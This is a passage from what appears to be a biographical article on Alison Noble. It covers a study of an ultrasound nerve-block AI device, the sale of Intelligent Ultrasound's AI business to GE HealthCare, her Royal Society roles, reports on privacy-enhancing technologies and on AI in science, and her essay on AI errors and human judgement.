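The device was associated with about one more correct view in every seven scans. That gain would be worthwhile, but the evidence for it is weak. The experts knew which scans had used the device, because the device stood next to the machine. Participants could look at the colours while naming structures, so the second result partly measures whether they could read the labels on the screen. The statistical test also treated the scans as independent, although each person did six. Bowness and colleagues calculated that a study of this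 size, if designed to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting such an effect on views, would have a 16 per cent risk of a false positive. They called for a larger study. They did not measure patient outcomes, such as failed blocks or injuries.

Intelligent Ultrasound funded this study, its employees contributed to the work, and the results went to European regulators. The paper lists Noble among five authors who were past or current advisers or consultants to the company, so she began that work in 2022 or earlier. The three experts who assessed the participants had not helped develop the device, but two of them had also advised or consulted for the company.

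### What GE HealthCare bought

On 18 July 2024 the listed group that owned Intelligent Ultrasound Limited, the original spinout, agreed to sell all its shares in the company to GE HealthCare, along with some related assets. The spinout was by then the core of the group's clinical AI division. GE did not buy the group itself, which had taken the spinout's name. The University of Oxford's profile of Noble says that GE HealthCare acquired the company, while Oxford's Institute of Biomedical Engineering says that it became a division of a listed group and was then sold. Both accounts are consistent with the 2024 agreement.

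The price was £40.5 million in cash, or about $51 million in GE HealthCare's announcement. About £31 million of this was for the shares, and £9.5 million repaid a loan that the spinout owed within the group. The sale closed on 1 October 2024, according to Intelligent Ultrasound's *Completion of sale of Clinical AI Business* (2024). The group kept its simulators and NeedleTrainer, a product for practising needle guidance. Together these brought in £10.0 million in 2023, compared with £1.2 million for the division it sold.

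GE paid almost 34 times the division's annual revenue, and more than three times the £12.2 million that the group had put into it, including the purchase price. But the group was selling from a weak position. Intelligent Ultrasound acknowledged that AI revenue had grown more slowly than forecast, and that it had not agreed terms with GE for all the products planned next. It had £1.0 million in cash at the end of June 2024, after using £2.0 million in six months.

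Surgical Science, a Swedish maker of medical simulators, soon bought the rest of the group. Maatouk (2024), in *Sweden's Surgical Science to buy Intelligent Ultrasound in £45.2m deal*, reported an offer of 13p a share, and the buyer completed the purchase on 18 February 2025 (Surgical Science, 2025). The group had expected to hold about £39.5 million in cash after the GE sale, so most of the £45.2 million price probably reflected money from GE. Investors who had bought shares at 12.5p in 2017 to fund the move into AI gained only 0.5p a share after seven years. Oxford calls the company a commercial success, which fits the price GE paid for the technology better than the return to these shareholders.

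### The products after the sale

GE took on the spinout's research and development team, including the group's chief technology officer, Nicholas Sleep. GE already sells scanners that include SonoLyst, and it said it would build the technology into more of its ultrasound machines.

The nerve-block device has fared worse. Its sales were below forecast before the deal. AccessGUDID's *ScanNav Anatomy Peripheral Nerve Block* (2023), an entry in the US government's database of medical devices, lists version 2.0 as "Not in Commercial Distribution". The entry was last updated on 24 October 2024, three weeks after the sale closed, and gives no reason. GE may have withdrawn the device or replaced that version. The group secured a ten-year licence to use a training version of the labelling software in NeedleTrainer Plus.

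GE also acquired two unfinished products. ScanNav Liver, for staging liver disease, was in early development. ScanNav FetalCheck estimates the age of a pregnancy and is meant for people with little training, using inexpensive scanners. It had no regulatory approval at the time of the sale, but researchers were already using it in Africa in a large trial of aspirin to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy involving high blood pressure.

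## Royal Society offices and views on AI in science

Noble first sat on a Royal Society committee in 2009, eight years before the society elected her a fellow. According to the Institute of Biomedical Engineering, she spent three years on its research grants panel and later five years on the committee for its Newton International Fellowships. She joined the Council, the society's governing body, in 2022. Since then she has worked mainly on the society's foreign relations and its advice about data and AI.

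### The office of Foreign Secretary

The society appointed its first Foreign Secretary in 1723, when the job was mostly writing to scientists abroad. In *The Royal Society, the Foreign Secretary, and International Relations*, Martyn Poliakoff, who held the office until 2016, writes that the Foreign Secretary now advises the society's president on international relations and often represents the president overseas. During the Cold War, he notes, the society kept in touch with Soviet scientists when most official channels were closed. More recently it helped broker an agreement for British and North Korean researchers to study Mount Paektu, an active volcano on North Korea's border with China. Poliakoff credits the society's independence for such results, although the government provides a substantial part of its funding.

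In July 2023, the Royal Society (2023) announced that it had confirmed Noble and Mark Walport as joint Foreign Secretaries. Walport had been the government's chief scientific adviser and then the first head of UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research. They succeeded Robin Grimes, a former chief scientific adviser to the Ministry of Defence, who had taken office in November 2021 (Royal Society, 2021). Officers usually serve for about five years, and the 2023 announcement gave no reason for Grimes's early departure or for dividing the post. Noble also became a Vice-President, as the society's other officers are, and from 2024 she and Walport chaired its International Committee together.

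That partnership ended in November 2026, when Walport left the post he had held since May 2023, according to the Royal Society's *Sir Mark Walport FMedSci FRS*. Noble's own term is unaffected. On 1 December the society announced that Krishnaswamy VijayRaghavan, a geneticist and former Principal Scientific Adviser to the Indian government, would share the office with her, evidently as Walport's replacement. VijayRaghavan will work from Bengaluru and is the first Foreign Secretary based overseas, according to the Free Press Journal's *Scientist Krishnaswamy Vijayraghavan Makes History As First Indian Appointed Foreign Secretary* (2026).

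The best-documented example of her international work is a two-day forum on AI in science that British and American researchers held in London in June 2024. Noble co-chaired the organising committee with William Press, treasurer of the US National Academy of Sciences. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *An inflection point for scientific research*, she also presented the Royal Society's new report on the subject, in a session that included a report by scientific advisers to the US president. She told the forum that research for the Royal Society's report had included work with the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The organisers wanted ideas for later work and did not ask participants to agree on recommendations, so the forum's results are hard to identify.

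### Privacy-enhancing technologies

Noble chaired the working group behind two Royal Society reports on privacy-enhancing technologies, which are methods for analysing data while limiting what the analysis reveals about the people in the data. Medical records are most useful when researchers can combine them across hospitals, but removing names does not make them anonymous, because a date of birth, a postcode and a rare diagnosis may be enough to identify someone.

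The 2019 report, *Protecting privacy in practice*, examined five technologies. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data and return an encrypted answer that only the holder of the key can read. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a processor that hides its contents even from the machine's operator. Personal data stores let individuals control who uses their records. The other two, secure multi-party computation and differential privacy, protect against different risks.

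Secure multi-party computation lets several organisations calculate a joint result without showing one another their data. Suppose hospitals A, B and C have 12, 7 and 20 cases of a disease and want only the total. Each splits its number into three random parts that add up to it, keeps one part and sends one to each of the others:

| | Part held by A | Part held by B | Part held by C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
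| A's cases | 50 | −31 | −7 | 12 |
| B's cases | −20 | 41 | −14 | 7 |
| C's cases | 15 | −9 | 14 | 20 |
| Published | 45 | 1 | −7 | 39 |

Each hospital adds up the parts it holds and publishes only that sum. The three published sums add up to 39, the right total, and no hospital has seen another's count. The method protects the inputs to a calculation, but the result can still reveal information about them. If A and B share their counts, they can subtract their combined 19 cases from the total and learn that C had 20.

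Differential privacy deals with the answer by adding random noise to it. Take two databases, D and D′, that differ only in one person's record. A method satisfies the definition if, for every possible set of answers S,

P(answer from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(answer from D′ is in S)

where ε sets the strength of the protection. With ε = 0.5, including one person can make any answer at most 1.65 times as likely, so an observer learns little about whether that person is in the data. For a simple count, the standard way to achieve this adds noise that averages 1/ε in size, or two cases here. An error of two matters little in a total of 39, but it would ruin the count for a disease with three cases. A smaller ε gives more privacy and more noise, and somebody has to decide how much accuracy to give up.

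The 2019 report recommended more research funding, early use by government and guidance from the data protection regulator. The second report, *From privacy to partnership* (2023), also covered federated learning and synthetic data (artificial records that imitate the statistics of real ones). It focused more on why so few organisations use the technologies, and called for technical standards and a national strategy. It also recommended that researchers and regulators study possible harms, such as the use of these methods to link datasets for surveillance.

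The Information Commissioner's Office, the regulator, published guidance in June 2023. The 2019 report had asked for this, but the timing alone does not show that the report caused it. Wider use has come slowly. In *Thinking & Doing Science in the Age of AI*, an essay for *Dædalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Noble (2026) still ranks getting approval to share and access data among the greatest barriers to research that uses AI. She adds that federated learning has rarely been used in research, apart from examples such as the analysis of COVID-19 data. Many data owners now let outsiders analyse records only inside a secure computing environment, and charge for it. The secure environment protects patients, but the fees favour companies and well-funded groups over early-career researchers.

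### The committee's report on AI in science

Noble chaired a second working group from 2022 to 2024. Its nine members came from universities, industry and policy, and the Royal Society published their report, *Science in the age of AI*, in May 2024. The report covers how AI is changing scientific methods and what governments, funders and universities should do about it. More than 100 scientists contributed through interviews and workshops. The society also commissioned a history of disruptive technologies in science, a classification of AI methods and a review of patents.

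The patent review found that about 74 per cent of all AI patent filings up to 2021 dated from the previous five years. This is good evidence of commercial interest, but weaker evidence of how many scientists were using AI or whether they were using it well.

The committee's main concern was that other researchers often cannot check results that depend on AI. To repeat such a study, they need its code, its data and enough computing power, but a company may keep the code or data private. Even with full access, they may not be able to tell how the model reached its conclusion. According to the Royal Society's *Opaque AI research tools could undermine trust and accuracy of scientific findings* (2024), a growing number of studies cannot be reproduced, which has raised doubts about their conclusions.

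One common mistake is to train a network on some images from a group of pregnancies and test it on other images from the same pregnancies. The network can score well by picking up features peculiar to those women or that scanner, then do much worse in another hospital. Readers can't detect this unless the researchers explain how they divided the images, which is why access matters. Interviews and workshops are a reasonable way to find out which of these problems worry scientists, but they cannot measure how often AI-based findings are wrong.

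The committee also worried that incentives might pressure scientists to use AI where an older method would do, or to become, in the Royal Society's phrase, "good at AI" rather than "good at science".

Its recommendations fall under four headings:

- **Shared infrastructure.** Governments, funders and AI developers should widen access to computing power and data. The committee suggested "CERN-style" regional facilities, after the European physics laboratory that many countries pay for jointly, so that universities could keep up with companies.
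- **Usable tools.** Funders and developers should make AI tools easier for scientists in other fields to use.
- **Open science.** Funders and scientific communities should make AI-based research follow open science principles. This could include agreements that give researchers access to the data behind a model.
- **Oversight.** Scientific communities should build the capacity to oversee the AI systems they use. One suggestion was red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get past a system's safeguards.

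Hospitals cannot freely publish their patients' scans, so researchers in Noble's field use both public and private datasets. In her *Dædalus* essay, she argues that open science is hardest in fields where groups have traditionally worked separately and treat their data as a competitive advantage. In her own comments when the report came out, she said that healthcare researchers had always balanced confidentiality against transparency, and that AI systems should be as open as possible. She also compared an AI system to "a scientific peer" whose insights a researcher would expect to be able to verify.

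It is difficult to trace what governments did with this advice. The clearest link is Noble, who in 2025 joined the expert group advising on the UK government's AI for Science Strategy. The government published the strategy that November, with data, computing power and people among its main themes. These overlap with the committee's recommendations, but almost any plan for AI in science would cover them. The Institute of Biomedical Engineering says that she joined the group but doesn't describe what she advised, so her influence on the strategy is unknown.

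### Noble's argument about errors and thinking

The *Dædalus* essay is a better guide to Noble's own views because she is its only author. She begins with the premise that all AI models make errors. Scientists have long dealt with faulty models, but she thinks opaque ones make it easier to accept a wrong answer, particularly one that fits the researcher's hypothesis.

This could distort research even if the model has no bias. Suppose a model produces 1,000 results, half for a hypothesis and half against it, and 10 per cent of each half are wrong. A researcher who hopes the hypothesis is true checks 80 per cent of the results against it but only 20 per cent of those for it, and finds every error in the results checked. That leaves 10 undetected wrong results against the hypothesis and 40 in its favour.

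Noble says peer review is unlikely to catch these errors because reviewers cannot rerun the models and have to trust the paper's description of them. She wants researchers to test their models rigorously for bias, accuracy, safety and explainability, which she shortens to BASE. She is surprised that few journals or conferences insist on this, and that they typically ask only for accuracy and sometimes explainability.

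The case for testing bias separately is strong. A model that is right for 98 per cent of 900 patients from one group and 68 per cent of 100 patients from another has an overall accuracy of 95 per cent. Reporting only the overall figure would hide a serious failure. The case for explainability is weaker, and some of the evidence against it comes from Noble's own group. In its study of clinicians' trust, which the essay cites, adding explanations to a model's estimates did not clearly improve decisions, and some clinicians did worse. Explanations may still help specialists find faults in a model, but a journal that required them would not necessarily make its readers better at spotting errors.

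Noble accepts a role for AI in research. She expects jobs to disappear where AI fully automates laboratory work. She also expects language models to end literature reviews "as we know them today", and allows that people may not be needed for long even to check the results. She describes peer review in many fields as broken because there are more papers than people available to review them, and she is interested in how AI and people might share the work.

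One method she mentions for sharing work between people and AI is learning to defer, in which the AI passes a task to a person when it is unsure. Ideally, the system would compare how likely the model and the available expert are to be right about each case. If the model has a 70 per cent chance and the expert has an 80 per cent chance, the expert should take the case, but if the expert's chance is only 60 per cent, the model should answer. This requires good estimates of both the person's and the model's abilities.

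Noble writes that AI may help with "the doing", but that the thinking "needs to remain the responsibility of the human". This is consistent with her comment in the University of Oxford's profile that the future is about augmenting human expertise. It goes further than the recommendations of the committee she chaired, which were mostly about access, openness and oversight.

### The forecast and the mathematics of 2026

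In the essay, Noble also acknowledges early demonstrations of AI systems that automate the whole process of discovery. But she expects that "for the foreseeable future" the tools scientists increasingly use will be assistive and narrow, tuned to one science and built on its data. At her 2024 forum, by contrast, the climate scientist Tapio Schneider described a cycle of theory, experiment and revision that AI might one day automate entirely.

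On 2 December 2026, within a year of the essay's publication, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. The conjecture, from the 1980s, predicts how often different class groups occur. Class groups measure how far a number system departs from the rule that every whole number factorises into primes in only one way. Radar Digital reported in *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (December 2026) that a team of AI agents did the work using an internal version of Gemini 4, with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano. A computer checked the main theorems.

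This counts against both parts of Noble's forecast. Gemini is a general-purpose model, not one built on the data of a single science, and "assistive" poorly describes agents that produce a proof while a mathematician guides them. The proof also makes her division between doing and thinking harder to maintain, since finding a proof is thinking by any ordinary standard.

Her forecast may still hold for most laboratories, since she was writing about the tools that scientists would commonly use. A computer can check each step of a formal mathematical proof, so it doesn't matter that nobody can see how the model came up with it. Most sciences lack this advantage. No program can do the same for a claim that a fetal heart is abnormal or that a drug works. Researchers have to test those claims on new patients, and the data can be biased or incomplete.

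Her arguments about verification and responsibility therefore still hold, and the Cohen–Lenstra result is a good example of the kind of checking she wants. A scientist can answer for a result that an AI system found, just as the head of a laboratory answers for its members' work. That becomes difficult if the scientist no longer understands the work well enough to judge it, so AI's effect on people's own abilities matters to her case.

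### Critical thinking and catastrophic risk

Noble cites only one study on that effect, Gerlich (2025) in *AI Tools in Society*. It surveyed 666 people of various ages and education levels and found that frequent users of AI tools tended to score lower on critical thinking. Gerlich attributes this to cognitive offloading, the habit of handing mental work to a tool. Noble takes the finding as a warning that scientists risk "losing the habit of thinking".

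The study cannot establish that AI use weakens thinking, because it compared different people instead of following the same people as they began to use AI. Those who already find critical thinking difficult may turn to AI more often. Age could also explain part of the pattern, since younger participants relied more on AI and had lower scores. A statistical analysis can show that the data are consistent with offloading linking AI use to lower scores, but it cannot show whether the AI use or the weaker thinking came first.

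Results from a general survey also may not apply to scientists in a laboratory. Using AI to write routine code may give one scientist more time to think about the experiment and lead another to stop questioning the results. A more direct test would randomly assign researchers to work with or without AI for some months, then have both groups look for flaws in a study without using AI. This correlation is weak support for Noble's worry, though the worry is plausible and her advice to protect critical thinking would be sensible even if the risk turned out to be small.

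Noble's published concerns are about unreliable findings, unequal access and the loss of human judgement. She does not discuss severe or catastrophic risks from AI in the essay, in her statements on the 2024 report or in Oxford's profile of her. The essay's notes cite a paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues with "Catastrophic Risks" in its title, but only as an example of work on automating discovery. The committee's report mentions that prominent computer scientists have warned of risks to humanity, and leaves the potential of artificial general intelligence outside its scope.
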